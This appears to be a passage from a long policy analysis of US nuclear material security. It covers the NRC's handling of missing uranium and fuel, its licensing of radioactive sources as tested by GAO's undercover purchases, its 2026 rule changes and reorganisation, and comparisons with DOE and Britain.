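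The losses may also have been innocent. Courthouse News, citing papers the CIA released, reported that the FBI thought the plant's "primitive" working conditions might have caused them. When the plant closed for good, more than 330 kg of uranium-235 was unaccounted for, most of it from the years when NUMEC ran the site. Mary Ann Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, suggested that digging up a nearby nuclear waste dump might be the only way to find out where the uranium went.

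### What the NRC told Congress

On July 29, 1977, a House subcommittee asked Lee Gossick, the NRC's senior staff official, whether anyone had stolen nuclear material. He answered that the agency had "no evidence that a significant amount of special nuclear material has been stolen". On August 8, he gave a second subcommittee the same assurance under oath and added that the commissioners held this view knowing what the CIA had told them in its briefing.

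Gossick did not attend the briefing. Its organizers said they were limiting attendance and that his job did not cover such matters at the time. The commissioners never agreed afterwards on what the agency should say in public. Strauss thought they had stopped making unqualified statements, but staff kept making them, and the commissioners themselves approved some.

The disagreement became open over the report on inventory differences. According to interviews the NRC collected for the inquiry, staff were hurrying to publish because Britain was about to release its own figures, a congressman was expecting the American ones, and someone had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. On August 2, Gilinsky objected to a sentence in the report that said there was no evidence of theft. He wanted it to say "no conclusive evidence". Staff told him the report was already at the printer and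 covered only the years since 1968, after most of the concern about Apollo arose.

They agreed to change the press release to make those dates clear. But the release still contained a sentence denying there was any evidence that a significant amount had "ever" been stolen. Gossick testified under oath six days after that meeting, with Gilinsky's doubts fresh in his mind.

Gilinsky wrote to Congress in December to say that Gossick had not spoken for him. The new chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then ordered the inquiry. According to the NRC's record of its letter to Congress, the commissioners later accepted that Gossick's testimony was truthful but incomplete, and fell short of the agency's duty to keep Congress "fully & currently informed". Gossick agreed.

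The NRC could not have published the CIA's information or told the public whether it was right, but it could have been accurate without doing either. Mattson's task force had already found suitable wording in April 1977, when it wrote that it had no basis for believing that significant amounts "have, or have not, been diverted". Gilinsky's wording would also have been better than Gossick's. The commissioners could have chosen one of these after the briefing and made sure that the official who testified for them knew why the wording mattered.

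By December 1977 Hendrie had written that the NRC should assume a diversion could have occurred at Apollo and design its requirements accordingly. This was a sensible conclusion, and it did not depend on whether the CIA was right.

### Missing fuel rods

Power plants can usually count their stock instead of estimating it from samples, because they receive finished fuel assemblies with serial numbers. Counting works less well when workers take an assembly apart. In 2000 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that it could not find two used fuel rods that workers had removed from an assembly in the 1970s. It concluded that the rods had most likely gone to a low-level waste site by mistake, and the NRC fined it $288,000.

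In 2004 two more plants reported missing pieces. Vermont Yankee found its two pieces in its storage pool a few months later. Humboldt Bay in California could not establish what had happened to parts of a rod that workers had cut up in the 1960s. Nobody found evidence of theft in any of these cases. The material was so radioactive that a thief would have struggled to handle it, and it contained far too little plutonium for a bomb. But the operators had gone decades without noticing that they had lost track of used fuel.

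GAO reported in 2005 that the NRC required plants to account for their used fuel but did not explain how to track individual rods and pieces. The NRC had also stopped routinely checking the plants' accounting in the late 1980s. It later made these checks part of its regular security inspections, once every three years.

In February 2026, as part of their overhaul of security inspections, NRC staff proposed ending these regular checks at power plants. Under King's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors would check accounting only "as needed", when a plant's work with nuclear material, such as replacing rods in an assembly, met criteria set in advance. The commissioners accepted most of the paper that April.

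Concentrating on the work that led to the earlier losses makes sense, but the staff's reason for dropping the regular visits is less convincing. They wrote that, based on the past ten years, the "historic events" behind the inspections no longer reflected how plants performed. Those events almost certainly include the missing rods. At Millstone and Humboldt Bay, it took more than 20 years for anyone to notice that fuel was missing, so ten years without a reported loss is weak evidence that none has occurred, especially if inspectors look less often.

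The change would not apply directly to the Category I fuel plants, where accounting matters most. King wrote that staff would consider similar changes there "where appropriate", consulting the plants and the Navy's reactor programme.

### The gap in Category II

Many of the small reactors that companies want to build would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. At just under 20 percent, about 50 kg of uranium contains the 10 kg of uranium-235 that puts a site in Category II. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported in July that DOE had made a third round of conditional commitments of this fuel, including material for a NASA mission to Mars and for a small reactor that Radiant Industries plans to deploy for the Air Force.

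The security rules for this category still date from 1979. In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC acknowledged that studies after September 11 had found "new vulnerabilities and risks" that these rules did not address. Leaving the rules alone was defensible in 2003, when no fuel plant held such material, but the agency knew about the gap for more than 20 years. Without new rules, it would have had to improvise requirements for each new applicant.

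The proposal would replace the present standard of early detection with prompt detection. It would also make each new Category II site analyse its own weaknesses, use several layers of protection and make sure security measures did not interfere with safety or accounting. The commissioners could add or remove requirements for a particular site. Existing licensees would not have to change anything, because the NRC considers their approved plans good enough.

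These are improvements, but the sites would still not have to defend against the theft version of the design basis threat. The NRC expects them only to delay a "bulk theft", since a thief would need a great deal of HALEU to be dangerous. This seems a fair compromise for a small reactor with one load of fuel, but it is harder to accept for a factory that supplies many reactors and might hold tonnes, because 10 kg and 10 tonnes of uranium-235 in HALEU fall in the same category. The commissioners could deal with such a factory if they chose to use the power to add requirements site by site.

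Elsewhere the NRC wants to relax its rules on nuclear material. It would require Category I plants to hold a maximum of three security exercises a year, down from four. Another proposal would end NRC security requirements for Category III material held by licensees that state governments regulate, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026). The states would still oversee that material.

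The agency also wants to make it easier to license plants that reprocess used fuel, as Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reported in June. Reprocessing usually separates plutonium, and accounting for it would be much harder at a large plant. If a plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakes with a standard error of 0.1 percent, or 1 kg, the three-standard-error limit would be 3 kg. That is more than the 2 kg that puts a site in Category I, so such a plant would have to rely heavily on guards, searches and checks at each stage of production.

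## Checking who gets a licence for radioactive material

Only a few sites hold material that could make a nuclear bomb, but thousands of hospitals, universities and companies hold other radioactive material. They use it to treat cancer, sterilise medical instruments, find flaws in welds and search for oil. Much of it comes as small sealed capsules called sources. Someone could combine a source with ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. The radiation would probably kill few people, but the panic, evacuation and clean-up could be very expensive.

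The NRC ranks radioactive sources in five categories drawn up by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are separate from the three categories for special nuclear material. Category 3 starts at the amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it unprotected. Category 2 starts at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Sources in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

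### Who issues the licences

States issue most licences for radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC transfer its authority over most of this material to a state whose programme protects the public adequately and is compatible with the NRC's own. The NRC reviews these "agreement states" and can take the authority back. Indiana became the 41st in September 2026. The NRC licenses users in the remaining states and nearly all federal users.

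About 960 licensees hold category 1 or 2 material, and states license about 780 of them, according to NRC (2026). Many more licensees hold smaller quantities. State licensing lets inspectors work close to the sites, but an applicant may face a stricter or looser check depending on the state.

### From application to delivery

An applicant for a licence describes the material it wants, how it will use the material, where it will keep it and who will be responsible for radiation safety. An examiner screens the application to see whether the organisation is genuine. If the regulator does not already know the applicant, an official must visit the site before the regulator issues a licence. The licence is a paper document that limits the type and quantity of material the holder may have.

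The buyer then approaches a seller, who must confirm that the buyer has a licence. For category 1 and 2 material, the seller has to check with the regulator or use the NRC's online License Verification System, introduced in 2013. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports about 11,000 of these transfers a year. For category 3, the seller can accept a copy of the licence as proof.

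The National Source Tracking System records each category 1 or 2 source from manufacture to disposal. Licensees must report a transfer by the end of the next business day. The system does not follow shipments in real time, and it does not cover category 3 sources.

Licensees with category 1 or 2 material must also follow Part 37 of the NRC's regulations, which the agency completed in 2013 to replace orders it issued after September 11. They must check the backgrounds of people who can reach the material unescorted, be able to detect intruders at all times and plan with local police. More general rules require licensees to keep smaller quantities secure.

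These rules have a gap because they apply only to material that a licensee keeps together. Some oil-industry firms store several category 3 sources in one room, and together the sources amount to category 1 or 2. If each source is in its own locked container, the NRC does not count them as one quantity, so Part 37 does not apply.

### GAO's undercover tests

In 2003 GAO recommended that the NRC verify how buyers would use radioactive sources before they could purchase any. The NRC agreed, but did not issue new screening guidance until December 2006. GAO then tested the system by posing as a buyer.

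| Test | What GAO presented | Result with regulators | Result with sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2007 | Two companies that existed only on paper | One licence, from the NRC; GAO withdrew the other application when a state planned a visit | Two agreed to ship more than the real licence allowed |
| Reported in 2016 | Three companies with empty rented premises | One licence; two regulators refused after visits | Two agreed to sell, for a combined category 2 quantity |
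| Reported in 2022 | Forged licences | GAO did not apply for a licence | Two shipped category 3 sources; a third order failed |

#### The paper company

In the first test, GAO sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to an agreement state. An NRC examiner phoned to explain what needed correcting, and the licence arrived about four weeks after GAO applied. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, Kutz, Aloise and Cooney told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* (2007). One seller offered them twice as many machines as they had asked for, with a discount.

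The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office before approving anything. There was no office, so GAO withdrew the application. That state had long required visits, while the NRC's guidance only suggested them. Kutz and his colleagues concluded that a routine visit, or even a web search and a few phone calls, would have revealed that the company was fake.

The NRC suspended its licensing of radioactive material while it decided on corrections, and issued interim guidance within two weeks. It also stopped presuming that applicants were acting in good faith, according to *Operation Radiation*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. From 2008, regulators had to visit applicants they did not know.

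#### The empty premises

The second test, in 2015, checked whether the visits worked. GAO rented vacant space for three companies, did nothing to make it look like a business, and applied for sources just below the category 2 threshold. In two cases the visiting officials asked enough questions to stop the application. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reported that in the third, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business. The regulator handed over the licence at the end of the visit, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

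The requirement was seven years old by then, so the failure was in carrying it out. White (2016), a senior health physicist at the NRC, wrote on the agency's blog that GAO had obtained a licence in only one of three cases. That is fair, but a real attacker would need only one. The agency wrote to all 37 agreement states, retrained staff and set up two working groups with state regulators. In 2019 it issued clearer guidance on who counts as an unknown applicant and added questions about security.

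#### The forged licences

The third test bypassed the regulators. Investigators set up five shell companies and sent forged licences to sellers. Two sellers took payment and shipped category 3 sources. GAO refused both deliveries, so the material never left the control of the seller or the shipper. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) concluded that someone could collect a category 2 quantity by buying from several sellers in this way.

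A foreign seller stopped another attempt by asking the state regulator about the licence. The state recognised that the licence was forged and called the FBI. The seller had no legal duty to ask, and it lost a sale by asking.

The NRC stressed that GAO had not tried to buy category 1 or 2 material, and said this was because GAO agreed that the controls on it were effective. GAO gave a narrower reason, that sellers had to verify licences for that material. The stronger controls probably work better, but the test did not show this.

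### The habit of trust

Three tests are too few to estimate how often a fraudulent applicant would succeed, but in each failure someone accepted a document or an assurance that a simple independent check would have disproved.

In 2007 the NRC's examiner asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to its office between construction jobs. This would be a useful precaution for a real company, but investigators had made this one up and had no office or construction site. They faxed the certification and got the licence. The examiner was checking whether the applicant knew how to use the material safely, as safety regulators usually need to, and assumed that the company was real.

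The guidance encouraged this by listing 12 possible checks but letting examiners skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. A fraudulent applicant tries to look ordinary, so checks that begin only after suspicion will miss the people they are meant to catch. Trust also has advantages, since nearly all applicants are presumably genuine and delays could keep equipment from hospitals. A mandatory visit is a good compromise because it takes little of an honest applicant's time and is hard for a fake company to pass if the visitor asks questions.

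After the NRC strengthened its own checks, the weakest point was the seller, who loses money by questioning buyers. The agency could have fixed this by requiring sellers to check licences by phone.

It also matters that GAO ran these tests. The NRC uses mock attacks to test its licensees' guards, but GAO was testing the NRC and the states. The NRC had changed its guidance shortly before the 2007 test and had required visits for years before the 2015 test, so someone reading its written procedures would have had little warning of either failure.

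### Why category 3 rules did not change

GAO recommended in 2016 that the NRC track category 3 sources nationally and make sellers verify category 3 licences with the regulator. NRC staff advised against both in 2017, saying the risk did not justify the cost. In December 2021 the commissioners overruled them on verification and ordered a rule to require it.

When GAO reported its purchases in July 2022, it urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to verify licences. The NRC agreed that sellers should do this but said it lacked "a sufficient basis" for an immediate order. It argued that GAO had considered how much damage an attack could do but not how likely one was, and that public comments would help it avoid unintended effects on medicine and industry. The argument about public comments is weak, because a seller could verify a licence with a phone call, and sellers already had to verify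 licences for more dangerous material.

NRC staff sent the draft rule to the commissioners in December 2022, ten months ahead of schedule. The commissioners did not vote until March 2024, when they split 2–2 with the fifth seat vacant, so the rule was not adopted. They had also split 2–2 in 2009 over a staff recommendation to track category 3 sources. By June 2024 the NRC had no plans to try again, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024).

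The NRC also kept paper licences. It decided in 2008 that replacing about 20,000 of them would be impractical and too expensive. In 2022 it said it would consider security features as part of the verification rule, but the commissioners then failed to approve the rule.

#### What counts as harm

The disagreement over category 3 is mostly about which harms to count. The NRC bases its security rules for this material on early deaths and serious injuries from radiation. A category 3 source in a dirty bomb would be unlikely to cause either, so the NRC sees little reason for stricter controls. An NRC spokesman told The Washington Times (2024) that this was still the agency's position.

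The Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that helps users protect and replace radioactive sources, also count economic damage. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in 2017 and 2018 that a dirty bomb with a category 1 or category 3 quantity could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in losses. A 2019 accident in Seattle makes it plausible that small amounts could cause large losses. Contractors breached a caesium source at a University of Washington building and released about 1.25 curies, less than a category 3 quantity. The building stayed closed until April 2021, and the accident cost $156 million.

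GAO calculated from the NRC's own estimates that tracking category 3 sources and adding their licences to the national database would cost about $27 million over ten years. At $24 billion for one such attack, the controls would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of an attack in that period by about 0.11 percentage points, or 1 in 900. Nobody knows whether they would, and the NRC could reasonably argue that the chance is already lower than that. But in 2017 its staff estimated the costs and did not quantify the benefits, so they never tested that argument.

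The NRC also cites a federal task force that has found "no significant gaps" that agencies are not already addressing. GAO pointed out that the NRC chairs the task force, which has reached the same conclusion in every report since 2006, even while the NRC was working on gaps GAO had found. In September 2024, GAO suggested that Congress order the NRC to count economic damage and tighten the category 3 rules.

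### The April 2026 proposal

The NRC's next move was to loosen the rules for categories 1 and 2. In April 2026, as part of its wider rewriting of its rules under Executive Order 14300, it proposed changes to Part 37 that it expected to save $111.7 million over ten years, almost all of it for licensees. The largest savings come from five changes:

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposal | Saving over ten years |
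|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher security training | Every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
| Confirming that category 2 material is still there | Every week | No fixed interval | $32.1 million |
| Rechecking people with unescorted access | Every ten years | No scheduled recheck | $5.4 million |
| Testing alarms and other security equipment | At least once a year, unless the manufacturer sets another interval | No separate requirement | $1.7 million |
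| Coordinating with local police | Every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |

Licensees would still have to repeat training after significant changes to their security, and contact police sooner if a change made the material more vulnerable. They would no longer need backup communications for their security systems. They could also rely on removing the ignition key to immobilise a vehicle carrying a source, because most modern keys contain a chip that the vehicle must recognise.

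The change for vehicles is sensible where they have such keys. The case for less frequent training, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the savings, is also reasonable.

Other changes save little and remove useful checks. The NRC estimates that testing alarms costs each licensee about $176 a year. It argues that licensees would notice a broken alarm without testing because they use their systems every day. Some faults show up that way, but a sensor that has stopped detecting intruders may look normal until someone breaks in.

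The argument against weekly checks has a similar weakness. Many category 2 sources are in daily use, so their users would quickly notice a loss, but the weekly check matters most for the sources that nobody is using.

The NRC justifies ending the ten-year rechecks by saying that none has led a licensee to revoke anyone's access. The requirement dates only from 2013, so the evidence covers little more than one round. Licensees could still withdraw access if they learned something worrying, but they would be less likely to learn it. Homeland Security considers trusted insiders the most likely people to attempt a dirty bomb attack. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, planned to release the material at a shopping mall. A ten-year recheck might not have stopped him.

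The published analysis estimates the savings but not any loss of security, which favours fewer controls. The staff's 2017 analysis for category 3 also favoured fewer controls, because it estimated the cost of new controls but not their benefits.

The proposal would also limit agreement states. The NRC wrote that they should delete the same requirements from their own rules to stay compatible, although they would get more freedom over police coordination. Uniform rules help companies that work in several states, but in 2007 the state that stopped GAO's fake company had gone beyond the NRC's guidance.

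A representative of the state regulators served on the group that wrote the proposal. The NRC asked the public about the ten-year rechecks, police coordination and a plan to stop collecting certifications for the officials who approve access. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety specialists, assigned the proposal to two of its sections, including its medical section. Comments closed on May 11, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the existing Part 37 requirements still apply.

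## Where security sits inside the regulator, and how other arrangements compare

Congress gave the NRC responsibility for both safety and security in 1974, but left it some freedom to choose which staff would do the security work. The agency created a separate office for that work in 2002 and dissolved it in 2026.

### Inside the safety offices

Before 2002, the NRC divided security work by type of site. Its reactor office covered power plants, research reactors, closed reactors and some storage of used fuel. Its materials office covered fuel plants, shipments, disposal sites and the remaining storage.

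One advantage of this arrangement was that the engineers who knew which equipment kept a reactor cool worked in the same office as the people who decided what the guards had to protect. But security had to compete with accident prevention inside each office, and it was neither director's main job. The reactor office was responsible for power plants in 1998, when the NRC cancelled its mock attacks despite David Orrik's dissent. The agency had no security office whose director could have argued for keeping them.

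### A security office of its own

A few weeks after September 11, NRC chairman Richard Meserve ordered a review of the whole security programme, including its organisation, staffing and training. He later told senators that the review had led the commissioners to set up the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response (NSIR) (Meserve, 2002, *Statement Submitted by the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

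NSIR opened on April 7, 2002, with about 90 staff from other offices and no increase in the agency's budget for that year or the next. It took over threat assessment, security policy, the security inspection programmes, material accounting, emergency response and contact with intelligence agencies. The NRC (2002) justified the change mainly as a way to coordinate better, since a single office could give more consistent answers and other federal agencies, including the new Office of Homeland Security, would know whom to call.

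A separate office also protects the attention and expertise devoted to security. The Senate committee made this argument in 1974 when it proposed a security bureau equal in rank to reactor safety. NSIR came close to that but did not start with the same standing, because its director reported to the official in charge of reactor programmes.

The evidence on whether the new office, NSIR, improved security is mixed. The NRC's fastest work after the attacks, including its first security order to power plants, came before NSIR existed. NSIR's staff later did much of the slower work, including the new threat standard and the restarted mock attacks. That work needed specialists who would stay with the subject for years.

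But gaps remained. Wells (2004), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told Congress that the agency still did not check that plants had corrected every security violation, or share lessons from one region's inspections with the others. A central office should be good at sharing such lessons. GAO also reviewed the research reactors that the NRC licenses and found that the agency still based their security requirements largely on rules written before September 2001. The NRC disputed parts of that review, while DOE generally agreed with it.

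Bringing the security staff together also had a drawback, because it put the threat analysts in the same office as the people who regulated the industry's defences. After GAO's 2006 audit, the NRC had to stop the analysts from handling the industry's comments.

### Dissolving the office

In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, without making security a separate division. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change focused the agency on national priorities for speeding up the safe deployment of nuclear technology (NRC, 2026).

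*NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, an analysis by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises licensees, called the reorganisation the agency's most significant since 1987. Most of NSIR's policy and emergency planning staff moved into two divisions of the reactor office. Its inspection work went to a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which also took charge of reactor inspectors in the four regional offices. The reorganisation was complete by September 18, according to a letter from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate panels that fund the NRC (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

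The NRC could do this without asking Congress because the 1974 act did not create NSIR. The act did create the reactor, materials and research offices, so only a new law can abolish those.

The best argument for merging is that safety and security measures can work against each other, and someone responsible for both is more likely to notice. The agency's own explanation was more general. Its page on the new structure, *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, mentions close coordination between related programmes and clearer accountability. Mike King, the agency's senior staff official, told Nuclear News (*NRC reorganization update*, 2026) that having the regions report to one office would make inspections more consistent.

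Consistency was a problem, because NRC inspectors found that plants had interpreted the recommendations in the October 2001 advisory differently. But the 2002 reorganisation was also meant to improve consistency, by putting the security staff together. The new reorganisation puts all reactor inspectors together and separates security inspectors from the people who write security policy. What inspectors learn from a mock attack now has to pass between two offices before it can change a rule.

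The new structure fits fuel plants less well. If the new inspection office has taken over all of NSIR's inspections, as Morgan Lewis described, then the managers of reactor inspectors oversee security at the two plants that hold enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, while the materials office oversees safety there. That would separate safety from security at the sites where theft matters most, although merging is supposed to bring the two together.

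The reorganisation also moved enforcement and investigations, which used to have their own offices. NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* says the chief inspector now oversees investigations, most reactor enforcement and the programme through which staff can formally disagree with a decision. The NRC conceded that splitting up enforcement might reduce efficiency somewhat. The change to the dissent programme matters more for security, because an inspector who thinks mock attacks have become too easy would now file a complaint with a programme run by the office that carries out the inspections.

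Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported that some employees saw the plan as a bureaucratic and political move more than a change to their daily work. That is plausible, since most of the same people would do the same jobs. A separate office matters most when budgets shrink or leaders change, because its director can object to losing staff and inspection hours. NSIR had already lost some of that protection. NRC's web page *Nuclear Security and Incident Response* listed an acting director and no deputy.

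The merger also came while the NRC was cutting security inspections by a quarter or more. On March 10, with the United States at war with Iran, Nieh defended the cuts to reporters, calling nuclear plants some of the best-protected industrial sites in the country and "probably not the most attractive target" (Camacho 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). But much of that protection dates from the programme he was reducing.

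### How independent the commission still is

Congress tried to protect the NRC's judgement from political pressure by giving commissioners fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Presidents had also exempted independent commissions from the White House reviews that other agencies' rules go through.

That exemption ended in February 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14215. The order requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House budget office before publishing them, and to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The NRC's rule on government test data, completed in October 2026, includes a section on this review. The NRC also sent the June 2026 security proposal to the budget office before publishing it.

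White House review can help security because the budget office can ask DOE, Homeland Security and the Pentagon for their views, and those departments would have to help if an attack overwhelmed a plant's guards. But the office's main job is to weigh costs against benefits, and security rules do badly in that comparison because nobody can estimate how many attacks they prevent. The law also bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. A reviewer outside the agency may push it to consider cost anyway, without having to defend the result in court.

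On June 13, 2025, the president removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. The White House cited no misconduct. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders pull in the same direction. Hanson said he was removed without cause and contrary to law.

A year later the Supreme Court made such removals much easier to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it struck down the similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interpreted the decision as covering NRC commissioners too. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, noted that the justices had decided only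 the trade commission's case, but considered similar protections elsewhere to be on "precarious legal footing". The Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day, but the NRC has no obvious claim to a similar exception.

The commissioners still have real powers. They vote on rules, appoint the heads of the main offices and must approve any reorganisation of them. In April 2026 they rejected part of their staff's plan for mock attacks. The Atomic Energy Act still requires them to ensure adequate protection, and courts can still overturn arbitrary decisions. According to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), the commission had all five members by January 2026, which made a deadlock like the one over category 3 sources less likely.

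Commissioners can now oppose the president less safely than before. In 2007 Gregory Jaczko could vote against parts of the threat rule and publish his reasons without risking his job. A commissioner who did that today, over a rule the White House wanted, could be removed. The commission's handling of the aircraft rule suggests that this risk may affect its decisions even when no one is removed. The NRC put that rule on its expiry list although, by its own account, the president's order did not require it.

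One can reasonably argue that the president should have more say over security than over accident prevention, because the threat standard divides defence between companies and the government, and the president commands the government's forces. But if the president's preferences determine that division, the public should know. Under the current arrangement, the commissioners announce the decision as their own expert judgement.

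### DOE and its own threat standard

Two other systems show how the NRC might have been designed. DOE owns its weapons sites, writes their threat standard, pays contractors to run and guard them, and inspects the contractors' work. In Britain, the government writes the standard, and one independent regulator checks both safety and security.

| | NRC licensees | DOE weapons sites | British civil sites |
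|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat standard | The NRC | DOE | A government department |
| Who provides the armed guards | The licensee | Mostly contractors, with federal legal powers | A specialist police force |
| Who checks the defences | The NRC | DOE | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Who pays for the guards | The licensee | The federal government | Mainly the operators |

DOE is the more useful comparison for theft because its sites and the NRC's Category I fuel plants hold similar material. For years the two agencies tried to keep their standards comparable. In 2000 the NRC added requirements for its fuel plants so that weapons-usable material in private hands would be as well protected as DOE's. In September 2004 Wells still described the two agencies' standards as similar, but DOE had already told Congress it would have to revisit its own standards.

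DOE revised its standard in 2005, while the NRC kept its 2003 one. GAO compared the two in 2007 and found that they differed. It did not say publicly which was tougher, because the details are classified. It recommended a common standard and wanted NRC licensees to have the weapons and legal powers that DOE's guards already had.

GAO traced the difference to how each agency used intelligence. DOE relied heavily on the *Postulated Threat*, an assessment led by the Defense Intelligence Agency that described likely threats to American sites with Category I material. The NRC had helped prepare it but did not think it applied to commercial sites. The NRC also limited its standard to threats it thought private guards could reasonably defeat. Before September 11, the two agencies had fully shared classified information about how someone might misuse the material, but they no longer did.

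DOE and the NRC both rejected a common standard. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) argued that the material came in many forms, some much more attractive to a thief than others, and that the amounts varied from site to site. It also said that the *Postulated Threat* was a Defense Department product, not the view of the whole intelligence community, and included a warning against using it alone to change security programmes. The NRC insisted that it and DOE kept each other informed about changes to their standards.

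Uranium metal is easier to turn into a bomb than uranium mixed into fuel. That justifies different standards for different materials, but not the agencies' practice of varying standards by owner. A group trying to steal enough uranium for a bomb would presumably choose the easier site, whichever agency regulated it.

The NRC's argument about the limits of private guards is also weaker than it seems, because most DOE guards work for private contractors too. The two groups differ mainly in their legal powers. Meserve explained in 2002 that the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE's contractors carry arms, make arrests and use force to protect nuclear property. Guards at NRC-licensed sites had to follow state law, and in some states they could fire only to protect themselves or someone else from immediate danger, so a guard who shot a thief running away with plutonium might have faced prosecution.

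The NRC had been asking Congress for almost 15 years to fix most of this. Congress gave it authority over weapons in 2005, but the NRC did not finish the resulting rule until 2023. This weakness therefore cannot be blamed on a safety agency's lack of interest in security. A dedicated security agency would have needed the same law, although it might have had more influence in Congress.

### Slow upgrades and the break-in at Y-12

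DOE was no faster than the NRC at writing a new standard after September 11. It issued its standard in May 2003, a few weeks after the NRC, and GAO examined why it had taken almost two years.

DOE's sites then took much longer to meet the standard. NRC licensees had new plans in place by October 2004, though the NRC had yet to test most of them. DOE gave its sites until 2008 to meet its revised standard. POGO, which had obtained an unreleased GAO briefing, reported that fewer than half of 11 weapons sites would be ready by then. POGO campaigns for tighter security, but GAO's published audits also described serious delays. Some of the difference probably comes from the harder task DOE had set, at large sites with old buildings, but the stricter standard gave little protection until sites met it.

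The worst public failure was at Y-12, the complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where DOE stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the main uranium storage building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered at it before a guard confronted them.

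DOE's inspector general reported a month later that alarms had gone off as the activists crossed the fences, but guards were used to false alarms and responded slowly. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. DOE officials at the site knew that equipment was waiting for repair but had largely left the contractors to manage it.

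The alarms, cameras and first response all failed during the break-in, at a site with federal powers, a tougher threat standard and decades of weapons experience. This does not show that armed thieves would have succeeded, because the activists did not get inside the building and had no means of stealing uranium, and guards might have reacted differently to gunfire.

The NRC's system had a comparable embarrassment in 1993, when a man drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and crashed through a door into the turbine building. According to Wells, it took four hours to catch him. The intrusion helped persuade the agency to require vehicle barriers. Neither incident is strong evidence of how often such failures happen. Both involved people who were not trying to cause a release or steal material, and exposed weaknesses that inspections had missed or tolerated.

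### Britain's merged regulator

Britain once had a separate regulator for civil nuclear security, the Office for Civil Nuclear Security, which was part of the government's trade department. In 2007 it moved into the nuclear branch of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. That branch became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011 and an independent public body in 2014.

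Security work stayed distinct after the offices merged. ONR has separate assessment principles for security and specialist inspectors to apply them. *The Threat* (2022), ONR's guide for those inspectors, advises them to consult colleagues who work on emergency planning and on identifying sabotage targets before they judge a site's plans. The NRC could run its merged offices in a similar way if it kept enough specialist inspectors.

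The larger difference is that a government department, not ONR, issues the threat standard, drawing on assessments from several other departments and agencies. The guide explains that the government owns the standard because it marks the level above which the government is primarily responsible for defeating an attack. It lists some threats as the operator's responsibility and others as the state's, but operators must still consider how to limit the damage from threats assigned to the state.

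This avoids two of the problems GAO found in the United States. The regulator's inspectors do not decide which attacks companies can afford to defend against, and the people who set the limit on what operators must handle also control the police and soldiers who deal with anything beyond it. The NRC has refused to fix such a limit, but Britain appears to manage with one. The British arrangement is no more open than the American one, since the standard is classified as secret and some sites cannot store a copy. Ministers who want new power stations also have a reason to keep the operator's share of the defence small.

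Britain also guards its nuclear sites differently. Since 2005 a specialist force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, has provided armed police at most civil nuclear sites, largely at the operators' expense. Its officers have ordinary police powers, so the British regulator does not have to work out what a private guard may legally do. The American debate over guards resumed in 2002, when Meserve told senators that the commissioners opposed a bill to make plant security a federal job. Congress did not pass the bill, so nobody knows how a federal guard force would have performed.

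### Would a security agency have done better?

A real attack on a well-defended site would be the clearest test, but none has occurred at an American reactor or weapons site since the NRC opened. Mock attacks are the next best evidence, but each agency runs its own exercises to its own standard and keeps most results secret. A site that fails a hard DOE exercise may be better defended than one that passes an easier NRC exercise.

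DOE is also an imperfect stand-in for a security agency. It makes weapons, runs the sites and polices itself, much as the AEC did before 1975. That arrangement probably caused some of the failures at Y-12, and a security agency with no production to protect might have pressed harder for repairs. Britain's old security office was closer to such an agency, but it left no public record of tests to compare with the NRC's.

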